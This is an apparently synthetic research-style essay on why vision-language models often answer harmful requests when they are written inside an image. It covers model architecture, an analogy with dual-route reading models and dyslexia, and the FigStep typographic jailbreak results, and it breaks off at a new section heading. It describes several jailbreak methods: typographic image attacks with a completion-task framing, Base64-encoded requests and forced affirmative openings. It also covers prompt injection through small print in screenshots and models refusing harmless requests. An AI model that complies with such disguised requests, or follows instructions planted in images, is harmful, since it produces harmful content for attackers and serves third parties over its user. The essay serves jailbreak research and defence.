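# Why safety training fails to cover text that arrives through an image

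## How text reaches a vision-language model, and how it learns to refuse

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as typed text. People use these models to read scanned forms, describe photographs and answer questions about charts. Words can reach the model through the text channel, when a user types them, or through the image channel, when they appear in a picture such as a photo of a sign or a screenshot of a message. The model receives words in the image channel only as pixels.

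Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and that safety training has relied mostly on typed text. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) reported in *FigStep* that several models would answer harmful requests once they were presented as text in an image. Such simple attacks are now much less effective against the leading models, as Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, though more elaborate visual disguises still work. It is not obvious why the channel should matter, since a model that can read a sentence in a picture can presumably also interpret the request.

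### Two paths for one sentence

When a user types "list three uses of vinegar", a program called a tokenizer splits the sentence into about half a dozen tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an identifying number, which picks out one row of a table that the model learned in training. The row is a vector, or list of numbers. In the smallest model of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, each vector has 2,048 numbers, according to the configurations in *ReLoop-UME* (2026). A token always maps to the same row, whatever font the user has on the screen. The vectors then go into the language backbone, the large network that does the rest of the processing.

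Now suppose the user sends the sentence as a picture, 512 pixels wide and 128 high. The same small model has a vision encoder, a separate network that cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 32 columns and 8 rows, or 256 patches, and the encoder turns each patch into a vector. A small network called the connector then compresses each block of two by two patch vectors into one vector of the length the backbone expects, as Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains. The backbone therefore receives 64 vectors for the picture, compared with about six for the typed sentence, and it handles both kinds in one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL, the preceding generation, as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token", where an embedding is a token's row in the table.

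The two kinds of vector still differ in origin. The 64 image vectors are computed from the picture, not looked up in a table, so none of them has to match a row that typed text could fetch. They change with the font, the size of the letters and where a patch boundary cuts through the "v" of "vinegar". The model never converts the picture back into typed characters on this path, so the backbone can recover the sentence only by working it out from the vectors.

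Some designs widen the difference between how images and typed text enter the model. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the backbone, whereas typed tokens enter only at the input.

### Vision added late, or present from the start

Developers can combine vision and language at different points in training. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) calls the traditional method late fusion. Developers attach a vision encoder to a language model already pretrained on text, then continue training on images paired with text. In early fusion, the model trains on both images and text from the start of pretraining.

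Qwen3-VL is a late-fusion model. Its developers started from existing Qwen3 language models and a ready-made encoder, and at first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. They then trained all three parts together on roughly a trillion more. Earlier open models often left much more of their original components unchanged. In the MiniGPT-4 models that Gong and colleagues tested, only the connector had been trained, and the backbone stayed exactly as released. One of those backbones was Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which had already learned to refuse, so the combined system had learned refusal only from typed text.

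In native multimodal pretraining, as *More Than Seeing* (2026) calls it, a single model learns from scratch on sequences that mix image patches with text tokens. It learns to predict the next token, but training scores only its predictions of text tokens, so it never has to predict an image. Alibaba has moved in this direction with Qwen3.5, released in February, which it describes as natively multimodal (Alibaba, 2026). Qwen's model card lists early fusion, whereas Qwen3-VL used late fusion.

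The label "native" is used loosely, however. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a "native" model trained jointly on about 15 trillion mixed tokens, but that model was built from Kimi K2, a language model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. It also still has an encoder and a connector in front of the backbone.

Which method works better depends on the measure. Liew and colleagues found that, with a fixed amount of data, early fusion protects performance on text, while late fusion predicts image captions with lower error, an advantage that shrinks as models grow. However, the lower error did not lead to better scores on vision benchmarks. Kimi Team likewise got better benchmark results by mixing in a little vision data early than by adding a lot late, scoring 65.7 against 61.5 on reading text in images.

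Early fusion might help with refusal, because the backbone has longer to learn that a sentence shown in an image means the same thing as that sentence typed. But neither kind of pretraining systematically teaches the model to decline requests; that training comes afterwards.

### How a model learns to refuse

Safety training uses two main methods. The simpler one is training on example answers. Developers collect requests, write or generate a good answer to each, and train the model to produce similar answers. The examples include both refusals, such as for a request for help with a burglary, and helpful answers, such as three uses of vinegar for the vinegar request. Without the helpful answers, the model learns to refuse far too much.

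The other method trains on preferences. The model produces two answers to a request, a person or another AI system picks the better one, and further training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) says that safety training for language models typically uses human preferences and AI feedback. In the image version, each record contains an image as well as the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) draws on two public collections of image safety data, SPA-VL with 93,258 training samples and BeaverTails-V with 27,390.

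Safety is a small part of this training, and much of the training data is text. Qwen Team used about 1.2 million example answers, two thirds of them with images or video, and filtered out pairs that might produce harmful content. Filtering keeps the model from copying bad answers but doesn't teach it to refuse. A later stage, in which smaller models learned from a stronger one, used only text. Kimi Team used only text even for the example answers, partly because good text data are much more plentiful. The resulting model could still locate objects, count them and read text in images, and a version also trained on image examples did much worse on visual tasks. This suggests that skills taught in text can carry over to images, but Kimi Team did not test whether refusal does.

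Harmful images are also harder to collect than harmful sentences. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) describe a moderation model they built for Nvidia, a separate classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They attribute the difficulty to the welfare of the people who have to look at the material, the cost of trained reviewers, and legal limits on sharing images of real people or copyrighted works. Only the legal limits are specific to images. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes another such classifier, adds that a language model can write unsafe text on demand but cannot produce unsafe images. Shieldstral's training set contained 45.2 million samples from open text collections and 4.5 million with images, and many of those images were safe ones included for contrast.

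The shortage exists partly because the data takes effort to produce. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) found that many harmful scenes appear too rarely on the web, and used seven image generators to produce about 26.8 million candidates. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) also checked how much the pictures in existing safety sets contribute. On SPA-VL, Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful answers to 4.0% of requests when it received only the text and 10.8% when it also received the picture, an increase the paper considers marginal. The picture made more difference with the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, raising the rate from 21.3% to 40.1%.

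D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) say in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that, for these reasons, vision-language models typically inherit their safety from the language backbone, with little safety training on images. Their remedy needs only text data. It uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal state when it refuses and when it complies.

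A shortage of data is a poor explanation for missing images of text, though. Photographs of crimes may be rare, illegal to share or distressing to label, but a developer who has a set of harmful typed requests can turn them all into images with a short script. In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4V, its first GPT-4 model with image input, on screenshots of a text refusal dataset, and nearly all the images that people labelled for the Nvidia moderator are either real photographs or text on a plain background. If a chatbot's safety training lacks written requests in image form, it is more likely that developers didn't think they were needed or that including them had side effects.

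### Mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues introduced the term mismatched generalisation, now the usual name for the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of data than safety training, so the model acquires skills that safety training doesn't cover. If a harmful request arrives in a form that the model can understand but its safety training didn't address, the model will answer it. They distinguish this from competing objectives, a weakness in which the attacker exploits the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe, for instance by demanding that the answer open with "Absolutely! Here's".

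Their main example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. A request in Base64 looks like gibberish to a person, but GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023, had evidently learned the code in pretraining and could follow instructions written in it. Claude refused a request for tools to cut down a stop sign when it was typed plainly, but answered it in Base64. Wei and colleagues could not inspect either company's safety data, so their explanation rests on the inference that the data probably contained nothing so unnatural. They also warned that larger models could make the problem worse, because scale brings new skills that safety training does not automatically cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies their explanation to compound attacks, on the hypothesis that tricks a model resists one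 at a time can succeed together by moving the request further from anything in its safety training.

Text in images seems to be a natural case of capability training covering more than safety training does. Developers put a lot of effort into teaching models to read images. Qwen Team collected about 30 million text-recognition samples from real images, synthesised a similar number to cover more languages, and trained its model to turn flowcharts into code. Nobody has published a refusal dataset for images that is close to that size.

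Mismatched generalisation predicts failure where an input lies far from the safety data, but it includes no way to measure that distance. Base64 seems clearly distant because it changes every character. A picture of a typed sentence is far from the typed sentence in its patches and vectors but identical in meaning. Which kind of distance matters depends on what the model's refusals respond to.

### The user's own request and the planted instruction

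Gong and colleagues define a jailbreak as changing a forbidden question so that the model is more likely to give a useful answer than if the user had asked directly. In a typographic attack, one type of jailbreak, the user puts the harmful request in an image as text and types an innocent-sounding instruction to deal with what the image shows.

Prompt injection can use the same kind of picture, but a third party writes the text in it. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a screenshot of a web page whose owner has added a line in small print telling AI systems to recommend the owner's product. Gong and colleagues call this conflict between the image text and the typed prompt a "power struggle", whereas in their own attack the two work together.

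The right behaviour also differs. In an injection attack, the model should treat the planted line as material to summarise, even if the instruction is harmless. If the small print asks for a reply in French and the model replies in French, the defence has failed. When the text in the image is the user's own request, the model can follow it. A user who photographs a note saying "list three uses of vinegar" should get three uses. The model should refuse only if the note asks for something harmful, so the question of how far safety training reaches mainly concerns jailbreaks. A blanket rule against following text in images would stop both attacks, but it would also make the model useless for photographed homework.

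### Counting successes and refusals

Experiments on jailbreaks report two main figures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. A refusal rate means little unless the reader knows whether the requests were harmful, because a perfect model would refuse all harmful requests and no harmless ones. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

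The two figures need not add up to 100%. Azulay and colleagues use the majority vote of three AI judges to sort each response into refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance, and count only full compliance as a successful attack. A model that misreads blurred lettering and comments on the typeface has neither refused nor complied, so its attack success rate can be low for reasons unrelated to safety.

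Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack or a refusal. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a successful attack, accurate or not, while Azulay and colleagues require clear and usable information. D'Incà and colleagues detect refusals by matching stock phrases such as "I am sorry", which takes little compute but will miss a refusal in unusual words.

The number of tries matters even more. Azulay and colleagues allow five responses per request and count the attack as a success if any one of them fully complies. If a model has a 10% chance of fully complying with any harmful request on each independent try, its attack success rate is 10% with one try per request. With five tries, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the same model's attack success rate rises to 41%.

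The single-try rate also doesn't determine the five-try rate. If a model instead always refuses 80 out of 100 requests and answers the other 20 half the time, one try per request still succeeds 10% of the time on average. Five tries will break about 97% of the vulnerable 20 and none of the rest, which is 19% of all requests. A single-try result of 10% can therefore correspond to a five-try result of 41% if the weakness is spread evenly over all requests, or 19% if it is concentrated in a few.

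## What dual-route models of reading predict about refusal

A vision-language model can take in the same sentence as tokens or as pixels, and its refusals may depend on which. Psychologists have studied a similar arrangement in human readers for half a century. According to the dual-route model, people pronounce written words both by looking up whole words and by assembling sounds from letters, and brain damage can impair one of these skills while leaving the other nearly intact. The theory concerns pronunciation, but the same reasoning can help researchers work out where a model's refusals take place, by examining where the two routes separate, where they meet, and what happens when only one is damaged.

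### Two ways to pronounce a word

The theory became popular in the 1970s. In 1973 the psychologists Marshall and Newcombe used it to explain the reading errors of people with brain injuries, and Forster and Chambers proposed the two routes for healthy readers.

The whole-word route works like a dictionary. Readers store the spelling and pronunciation of each word they know, and use the spelling to look up the pronunciation. This works for any familiar word, however odd its spelling, but not for a word the reader has never met. The letter-to-sound route relies on general rules. It splits a word into graphemes, which are letters or groups of letters that stand for one sound, such as the "th" and "igh" in "thigh", and gives each its usual sound.

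The two routes produce the same pronunciation for "mint" but different ones for "pint", because the whole-word route gives the correct vowel while the rules make the word rhyme with "mint". The invented word "zint" has no stored entry. The whole-word route may weakly activate similar words such as "mint" and "hint", but only the rules give a complete pronunciation.

In *DRC* (2001), Max Coltheart and colleagues turned the theory into a computer program, the dual-route cascaded model. Both routes share the first stages, in which the program detects the strokes of each printed letter and activates units that stand for letters. The routes then separate and rejoin at a set of units for phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, where their activation combines. The program pronounces the word once its phonemes reach a set level of activation.

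The program works in small time steps. The whole-word route first reaches the phonemes at step 4. The letter-to-sound route starts at step 10 with the first letter and takes in another about every 17 steps, so for "pint" it has only the "p" until step 27. By the time it takes in the "i" and begins to activate the vowel of "mint", the whole-word route has been activating the correct vowel for more than 20 steps. The program therefore usually produces the correct vowel, but the conflict delays its answer. Human readers show the same delay, and it is longer when the irregular part comes earlier in the word. It is longer for "chef" than for "shoe", and longer for "shoe" than for "crow".

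Healthy readers mostly pronounce irregular words like "pint" correctly, but take longer to do so. This fits better with two routes that pool their activation than with a race between them, as psychologists often described it, where the winner decides the pronunciation. In a race, "pint" would come out wrong whenever the letter-to-sound route won. In *Using electrophysiological correlates of early semantic priming to test models of reading*, Perry (2022) asked 25 adults to read uncommon words aloud. They made errors on about 4% of the irregular words, such as rhyming "pint" with "mint", and on fewer than 1% of the regular ones.

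### What brain damage separates

Much of the evidence for two routes comes from people who read well until a brain injury. Those with surface dyslexia still read regular words and invented words almost normally but often misread irregular ones, usually by giving them the regular pronunciation. For example, they rhyme "pint" with "mint" and start "island" with "iz". They make the most errors on rare irregular words. One well-studied patient, K.T., read 47% of common irregular words correctly and 26% of rare ones. Another, M.P., read 93% and 73% correctly.

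Phonological dyslexia is the reverse. People with this disorder can read familiar words, including "pint", but have trouble sounding out "zint". It became part of the evidence later. The three disorders Marshall and Newcombe described in 1973 were surface, deep and visual dyslexia, as Lambon Ralph and Ellis (1997) recount in *"Patterns of paralexia" revisited*.

Psychologists call this pair of opposite patterns a double dissociation. Either disorder alone would be weak evidence for two routes. If patients only ever had trouble with invented words, those words might just be harder, so any damage to a single reading system would affect them first. But difficulty alone can't explain why "zint" is harder than "pint" for one patient and easier for another. Coltheart and colleagues also reproduced both patterns in their program. Slowing its access to stored words produced the errors of surface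 dyslexia, and slowing the letter-to-sound route produced those of phonological dyslexia.

The two disorders are not equally common. *Common predictors of spoken and written language performance in aphasia* reports that 59% of one group of patients had phonological dyslexia and none had surface dyslexia, while another 34% could read too few real words to fit either pattern. According to *Stroke disconnectome decodes reading networks*, phonological dyslexia usually follows large lesions around the deep groove on the side of the left hemisphere, while surface dyslexia goes with damage towards the front of the temporal lobe. Researchers who recruit patients with only one kind of injury could therefore miss half of the dissociation.

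### A rival in which the division of labour is learned

The main rival theory is the triangle model, whose three corners are spelling, sound and meaning. A network learns from examples to turn any spelling into sound, without a list of stored words or pronunciation rules, and a second pathway reaches the sound through the word's meaning. *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (Plaut, McClelland and colleagues, 1996) reported that networks trained on regular and irregular words could pronounce invented words as well as skilled readers do. Critics replied that the networks still failed on strings such as "jinje", because no word in the training set ended that way.

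Meaning helps most with words like "pint", whose spelling on its own activates two vowels because "mint" and "hint" favour the wrong one. Patterson and Behrmann (1997), in *Frequency and Consistency Effects in a Pure Surface Dyslexic Patient*, explain that the word's meaning then helps the reader settle on the right one. On this theory, surface dyslexia results from losing that help.

How much each pathway contributes to reading depends on training. In one simulation, Plaut and colleagues trained the spelling-to-sound pathway while an artificial signal stood in for help from meaning. After 400 passes through the training words, the pathway alone could read about 70% of rare irregular words. After 2,000 passes, it could read only about 30%. Because the signal helped with the difficult words, the pathway gradually lost the ability to read them by itself. Removing the signal after 400 passes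 gave roughly M.P.'s pattern of errors, and removing it after 2,000 gave roughly K.T.'s.

M.P.'s case suits this theory in other ways. She had lost most of her understanding of words. When asked to match a spoken word to one of five pictures, she was right 12 times out of 40, when guessing would give 8. Patterson and Behrmann also tested how far similarly spelled words affected her reading. Her pronunciations of regular, irregular and invented words all depended on how consistently similar words were pronounced. Strict rules would not predict this. "Hook", for example, breaks the usual rule for "oo" but sounds like "look" and "book", and that similarity should not help a reader who applies strict rules. Patterson and Behrmann thought one graded procedure explained the results better than two separate ones, though they noted that Coltheart's program allows similar words some influence.

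Other patients are hard for the triangle model to explain. Some people with a severe loss of word meaning still read irregular words normally. The model also attributes phonological dyslexia to a general problem with speech sounds, but *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* describes a patient, H.B., who read invented words normally despite being very poor at tasks such as separating the first sound from a spoken word.

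Perry's experiment also favours dual-route models. The triangle model predicts that irregular words will draw on meaning early, at least in some readers, while dual-route models allow regular words to reach their meaning sooner. Perry showed people a related or unrelated word before each target and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The related word had an early effect with regular targets, as dual-route models predict.

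The second route may not be necessary to explain how fast healthy people read. Hendrix, Ramscar and Baayen (2019) built NDRA, a single-route model that pronounces an invented word using the real words it resembles. It matched human reading times at least as well as the leading dual-route models. That fit does not explain the patients' errors, which are a separate test.

### What brain imaging can settle

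The two theories are hard to tell apart with brain scans because, as Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) point out in *The reading brain*, each includes one pathway that works on parts of words and another that works on whole words. Evidence of two pathways in the brain therefore supports what the theories share, but does not show whether the brain stores a list of words or spreads its knowledge of them over a learned network.

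The two pathways are hard to separate in a brain scanner. Danelli, Marelli and colleagues (2015), in *Framing effects reveal discrete lexical-semantic and sublexical procedures in reading*, explain that regular and irregular words each activate both routes, although a reader may need only one to get the right answer. However, two reviews of earlier scans found that invented words produced more activity in the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, while real words produced more in several other areas, including the front of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain.

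Danelli and colleagues tried to remove differences between the words themselves. They had 20 Italian speakers read ordinary two-syllable words in lists that also contained either invented words or words whose pronunciation the rules do not determine. Brain activity for the ordinary words did depend on the type of list, but the front of the fusiform gyrus was more active in the lists with invented words, roughly the opposite of what the reviews had found.

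Two routes can also run through the same brain areas, so a list of active areas would not distinguish them. *Testing for the Dual-Route Cascade Reading Model in the Brain* (Levy, Pernet and colleagues, 2009) used scans of 15 people to estimate how strongly four reading areas influenced one another. For real words, a visual area directly influenced the parietal cortex, with an estimated strength of 0.43. For invented words, the direct influence was close to zero, and the signal appeared to pass through another area first.

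Interfering with a connection gives more direct evidence than observing it. *White matter disconnectivity fingerprints causally linked to dissociated forms of alexia* reports that briefly inactivating different connections in the brain produced different kinds of reading loss. But further comparisons did not confirm one connection's apparent role in phonological dyslexia.

### From human readers to vision-language models

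Token lookup in a vision-language model resembles the whole-word route, because both retrieve something already stored. Reading from an image resembles the assembly route, because a patch may show only a fragment of a word. The two streams meet in the language backbone, much as the human routes meet at the phonemes. The analogy is useful mainly for the tests it suggests, and other versions are possible.

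In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to text-only language models, treating tokens as the equivalent of letters. They studied how models copy material from earlier in a prompt and identified two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Token heads copy one token at a time, while concept heads copy the meaning of a whole word, which the model can then express in another language.

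When Feucht and colleagues disabled the token heads in Llama 2, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words. Disabling the concept heads impaired its ability to translate and supply synonyms, but not to copy text literally. The model could still copy ordinary English words in either case, just as people with either form of dyslexia can still read "mint". With 32 token heads disabled, the model also began to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient of Marshall and Newcombe's read "canary" as "parrot". The pattern was similar in two other models and less clear in a fourth.

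All of this happened inside the backbone, after the token lookup, so the input channel alone doesn't determine which parts of the backbone process a sentence. A typed sentence can take more than one route through a model, and it might share most of its processing with a sentence that arrives in an image.

The analogy with human reading fails in places. In people, both routes start from the same print and work on every word together. A vision-language model processes a sentence only through the channel it arrived in, so it has no equivalent of "pint", a word whose pronunciation the two human routes disagree about.

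Invented words do not distinguish the text channel from the image channel either, because the text channel can accept any string. A tokenizer splits "zint" into smaller pieces that have rows in the embedding table. The vision encoder may also learn to recognise common words as wholes, and reading from an image would then involve some lookup too.

The theory is also about pronunciation, whereas refusal depends on what a request means. Psychologists have proposed two routes to meaning as well, but evidence for two routes to speech doesn't show that those exist. Finally, the theory doesn't cover refusal, which usually happens after a person has read the sentence.

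The method used to test dual-route models applies to refusal better than the details of the models do. Researchers can damage one part of an AI model at a time and see which abilities survive, with far more precision than brain injuries allow in people. The triangle model of reading suggests that a pathway may not learn, or may not keep, an ability that training never requires of it. If nearly all the harmful requests in safety training are typed, training doesn't require the AI model to connect image vectors to refusal, even if those vectors carry all the necessary information.

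### Where a refusal check could sit

Suppose something in the model checks whether a request is harmful. This "refusal check" could be a separate component or a pattern spread over many layers. It might act only on the typed-text path, or at the point where the two paths meet, or later, after the model has identified the type of task.

A refusal check that covers only typed text cannot be in the token table, because the table gives "kill" the same vector in "kill a frozen program" and "kill a neighbour". Only the backbone combines the word with its context. The check would have to be a part of the backbone that responds to some property of token vectors that image vectors lack.

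The token-channel account supposes that a model can understand a request in an image and still answer it, because the refusal check never responds to text that arrives as pixels.

In **the shared-meaning account**, the refusal check comes after the text and image paths meet. The channel makes no difference once the backbone has extracted the request's meaning, so refusal fails only where the model misreads. This makes successful attacks rather hard to explain, because a model that misses the harmful word altogether cannot give a useful harmful answer. For an attack to succeed, the model would have to misread the request while deciding whether to refuse, then recover the meaning while writing the answer.

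**The displaced-signal account** also has one check for both channels, but the signal that reaches it from an image is weaker than the signal from typed text, or shifted. A little arithmetic shows why the two differ. Let *s* be the strength of the refusal signal, which could be how far the model's internal state lies along the refusal direction, and suppose the model refuses whenever *s* is above 0.6. A harmful typed request scores 1.0 and a harmless one 0.2. For the same requests in an image, suppose that

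*s*(image) = *a* × *s*(text) + *b*

where *a* weakens or strengthens the signal and *b* shifts it.

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, the signal is weakened. The harmful request scores 0.5 in an image and the model answers it, while the harmless one scores 0.1. If *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.5, the signal is shifted. The harmful request again scores 0.5, but the harmless one scores −0.3, so the two are as far apart as they were in text. Adding 0.5 to every image score would fully correct the shifted signal, but it would work badly for the weakened one because it would raise the harmless request to 0.6, right at the threshold.

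A shift can also raise the score. If *b* is +0.5, the harmless request scores 0.7 and the model refuses it only because it came in a picture. The displaced-signal account can therefore explain over-refusal as well as successful attacks, which makes it harder to refute. It is also hard to distinguish from the token-channel account, since a signal weakened almost to nothing looks the same as no signal.

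**The framing account** gives the channel a smaller role. The innocent-sounding instruction in a typographic attack makes the exchange resemble an ordinary reading or completion exercise. Perhaps the model goes along with the exercise and would do so even if the user typed all of it. This explanation is closer to the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described than to mismatched generalisation, because the harmful request could be in a form that safety training covers well.

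### Four tests that could separate the accounts

The accounts predict different results when researchers compare matched requests, check for misreading, disable parts of the model, or train it further on typed text.

| Account | Matched requests | Misreading | Disabling text-refusal neurons | Text-only safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-channel | Far fewer refusals for images, even when the model reads perfectly | Clearer lettering brings no more refusals | Typed refusals stop, but any image refusals continue | Typed refusals rise and image refusals do not |
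| Shared-meaning | Equal refusals wherever the model reads correctly | Refusal fails only on misread requests | Refusals stop in both channels together | Refusals rise about equally in both channels if the text is legible |
| Displaced-signal | Different refusal rates, especially for borderline requests | A gap remains with perfect reading, and may widen with poor reading | Refusals stop in both channels, starting with the one that has the weaker signal | Refusals rise in both channels, by less in images if their signal is weaker |
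| Framing | Equal refusals if the framing is the same, and different ones if it changes | Little effect, provided the model can follow the task | Refusals stop in both channels together | Refusals rise in both channels, mainly for framings like those in training |

Matched requests need the same framing as well as the same harmful words. A researcher who compares a blunt typed question with a picture of an unfinished list has changed both the channel and the framing. A fair design uses four versions: the blunt question typed, the blunt question in an image, the list typed, and the list in an image. If both lists get answers and both questions get refusals, framing is the likely cause. If both image versions get answers and both typed versions get refusals, the channel is the likely cause. Each version must also get the same number of tries.

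A researcher can check for misreading by asking the model to copy out the text in the picture, preferably in a separate conversation. Once the model has written the request out, the words are in its context as tokens that the backbone can use. The token-channel account predicts that copying the request first will bring the refusal back, so testing copying and refusal in the same conversation would hide the failure under study.

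If a model correctly copies a request from an image and then gives a harmful answer, but refuses the same request when it is typed with the same framing, that would be strong evidence against the shared-meaning account. It would not completely rule the account out, because a model might read more carefully when its task is to copy.

The third test imitates brain damage. Researchers first find the neurons (individual units of the network) that the model needs to refuse typed requests. They then disable these neurons and check whether the model still refuses requests in images. The model must normally refuse at least some image requests. It must also still be able to read and converse after the damage, because otherwise a lack of refusals might only mean that it no longer works.

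Damage to a single harm check can stop a model from refusing requests in images while it still refuses the same requests when typed, if images give the check a weaker signal. Suppose a harmful request scores 1.0 when typed and 0.7 in an image, and the model refuses anything above 0.6. Damage that removes a fifth of the signal would reduce the scores to 0.8 and 0.56, so the model would stop refusing only the image. Convincing evidence for a separate image check would be a double dissociation, as with the dyslexias, in which disabling one set of neurons stops only refusals of typed requests and disabling another stops only refusals of requests in images.

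The last test is to train a model further on typed harmful requests and measure its refusals of pictured ones before and after. The test also needs harmless requests in both channels, because otherwise a model that learned to refuse every picture would seem to have transferred its training perfectly. On the displaced-signal account, enough training on typed requests might eventually cover images, but the model could also refuse more harmless typed requests. If training lowered the refusal threshold from 0.6 to 0.45, the model would refuse a harmful image request that scored 0.5, along with any harmless typed request that scored above 0.45.

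Several accounts can be true of the same model. A weak image signal could be just enough to trigger a refusal when the question is blunt, but not when the user presents it as an exercise. Which accounts apply may also vary between models. The token-channel account is more plausible for a model whose backbone learned to refuse before it received any images than for one that learned from mixed images and text throughout.

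## Attack experiments with requests written in images

The best-known attack of this kind is FigStep, which Gong and colleagues released in 2023 and published at the AAAI conference in 2025. It rewords the harmful request and puts it in an image, with a typed instruction that makes answering look like finishing a piece of writing. The main results are for models that are long out of date, but a smaller follow-up experiment is still useful because it comes close to the four-version comparison that would separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the framing.

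### What FigStep found

Gong and colleagues took ten topics from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, such as hate speech and malware, and had GPT-4 write 50 harmful questions on each. They put the 500 questions to six open models: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, three versions of MiniGPT-4, and CogVLM. They tried each question five times and counted the attack as a success if any answer was harmful. People judged the responses, 66,000 over the whole study.

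The average attack success rate was 44.8% with typed questions and 82.5% with FigStep, but the increase varied widely between models. For one version of MiniGPT-4, the rate rose only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because its backbone already refused almost nothing. The version with the unaltered Llama 2 backbone is more informative, and its rate rose from 23.8% to 82.6%.

The Llama 2 version answered 23.8% of typed questions overall, but it answered dangerous ones less often. Three of the ten topics were requests for expert advice, and it answered 67.3% of those when they were typed. On the other seven topics, it answered 5.1% of the questions when they were typed and 76.9% when they were presented with FigStep.

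CogVLM showed the largest rise, from 8.2% for typed questions to 87.0% for FigStep, but the typed result is misleading because, as Gong and colleagues noticed, the model often misunderstood typed questions. When asked about a hacking technique with no image attached, it replied that the image mentioned no specific method. That reply counted as safe even though it was not a refusal. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% for typed questions and 81.6% for FigStep, which cuts the gap from about 38 percentage points to 29.

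A model's confusion could also make the attack look weaker. The smaller MiniGPT-4 model built on Vicuna, another open language model, gave harmful answers to only 68% of FigStep requests, and many of its other answers were meaningless or invented.

The attacks often succeeded even without repeated chances to draw an unusual answer. On a subset of 50 questions, a single try succeeded 82% of the time with the larger LLaVA and about 60% with CogVLM and the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4. When Gong and colleagues reduced the randomness in the models' answers to about zero, so that each model gave roughly its most likely answer, the five-try success rates were still 82% for LLaVA, 58% for MiniGPT-4 and 44% for CogVLM.

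### Changing the channel and the framing separately

Gong and colleagues used the same 50 questions to test which parts of the attack mattered. They sent each question to the three models in six versions, again with human judges and five tries. "Completion task" below means the typed instruction that presents the answer as a piece of writing to finish.

| What the user sent | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
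|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Reworded request, typed | 16% | 28% | 0% |
| Reworded request and completion task, all typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Reworded request in an image, nothing typed | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Plain question in an image, with a typed instruction to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Reworded request in an image, with a typed completion task (FigStep) | 92% | 90% | 82% |

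The third and last rows contain essentially the same words. Moving the request from typed text into the image raised the success rate from 60% to 92% on LLaVA, from 30% to 90% on MiniGPT-4 and from 0% to 82% on CogVLM. CogVLM's 0% may again reflect confusion, but MiniGPT-4's rise is hard to explain that way. Gong and colleagues concluded from these results and a plot of the models' internal states that the models' safety training does not cover image vectors.

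This does not fully explain the results, contrary to the token-channel account, because the plain question in an image succeeded only 0%, 26% and 4% of the time. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 16 of the 50 questions when they were typed and to none when they were in an image. To get an answer, an attack had to change the task around the request as well as put the request in an image.

Gong and colleagues say the plain question failed because a direct question is more likely to trigger the model's safety training, even when it appears in an image. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with their main conclusion because it implies that safety training does cover text in images to some extent.

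The models also may not have refused at all. The published results give the share of harmful answers without separating refusals from misunderstandings. Gong and colleagues attribute the low success of images sent with no typed text to the model failing to understand what the user wants, and the same could have happened with the plain questions. The models could probably read those questions, because they read very similar words well enough to answer them in the full attack, but they might still have handled the instruction badly, perhaps by describing the picture. LLaVA's 0% is strong evidence against the token-channel account if the model refused, but it shows little about refusal if the model was confused.

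On MiniGPT-4, the completion task worked three times as often when the request was in an image as when it was typed, so framing alone doesn't explain the table either. Compared with the plain typed question, putting the question in an image raised MiniGPT-4's rate by 8 points, the typed completion task raised it by 12, and both changes together raised it by 72. The test had only 50 questions, so the 8-point rise is four questions and could be chance, but the 72-point rise is 36 questions.

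The displaced-signal account can explain this pattern if framing also lowers the signal. Suppose a plain typed question gives a refusal signal of 1.0 and the model refuses anything above 0.6. If the image lowers the signal by 0.3 and the completion task lowers it by another 0.3, either change alone leaves 0.7 and the model still refuses. Both together leave 0.4, and the model answers. The account fits MiniGPT-4 well but LLaVA less well, because a weaker signal should not have made LLaVA answer fewer plain questions.

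The typed requests came with no picture, so putting the request in an image changed both where the request appeared and whether the model had a picture to look at. CogVLM's remarks about a missing image suggest that the presence of a picture can matter. A control that paired typed requests with a blank or irrelevant picture would have separated the two effects.

The three models also connect vision to language in different ways. MiniGPT-4 leaves the backbone unchanged, LLaVA trains it further, and CogVLM adds weights to every layer of the backbone to handle images. FigStep worked on all three, so its success can't depend on any one of these designs.

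### Other evidence that the task matters

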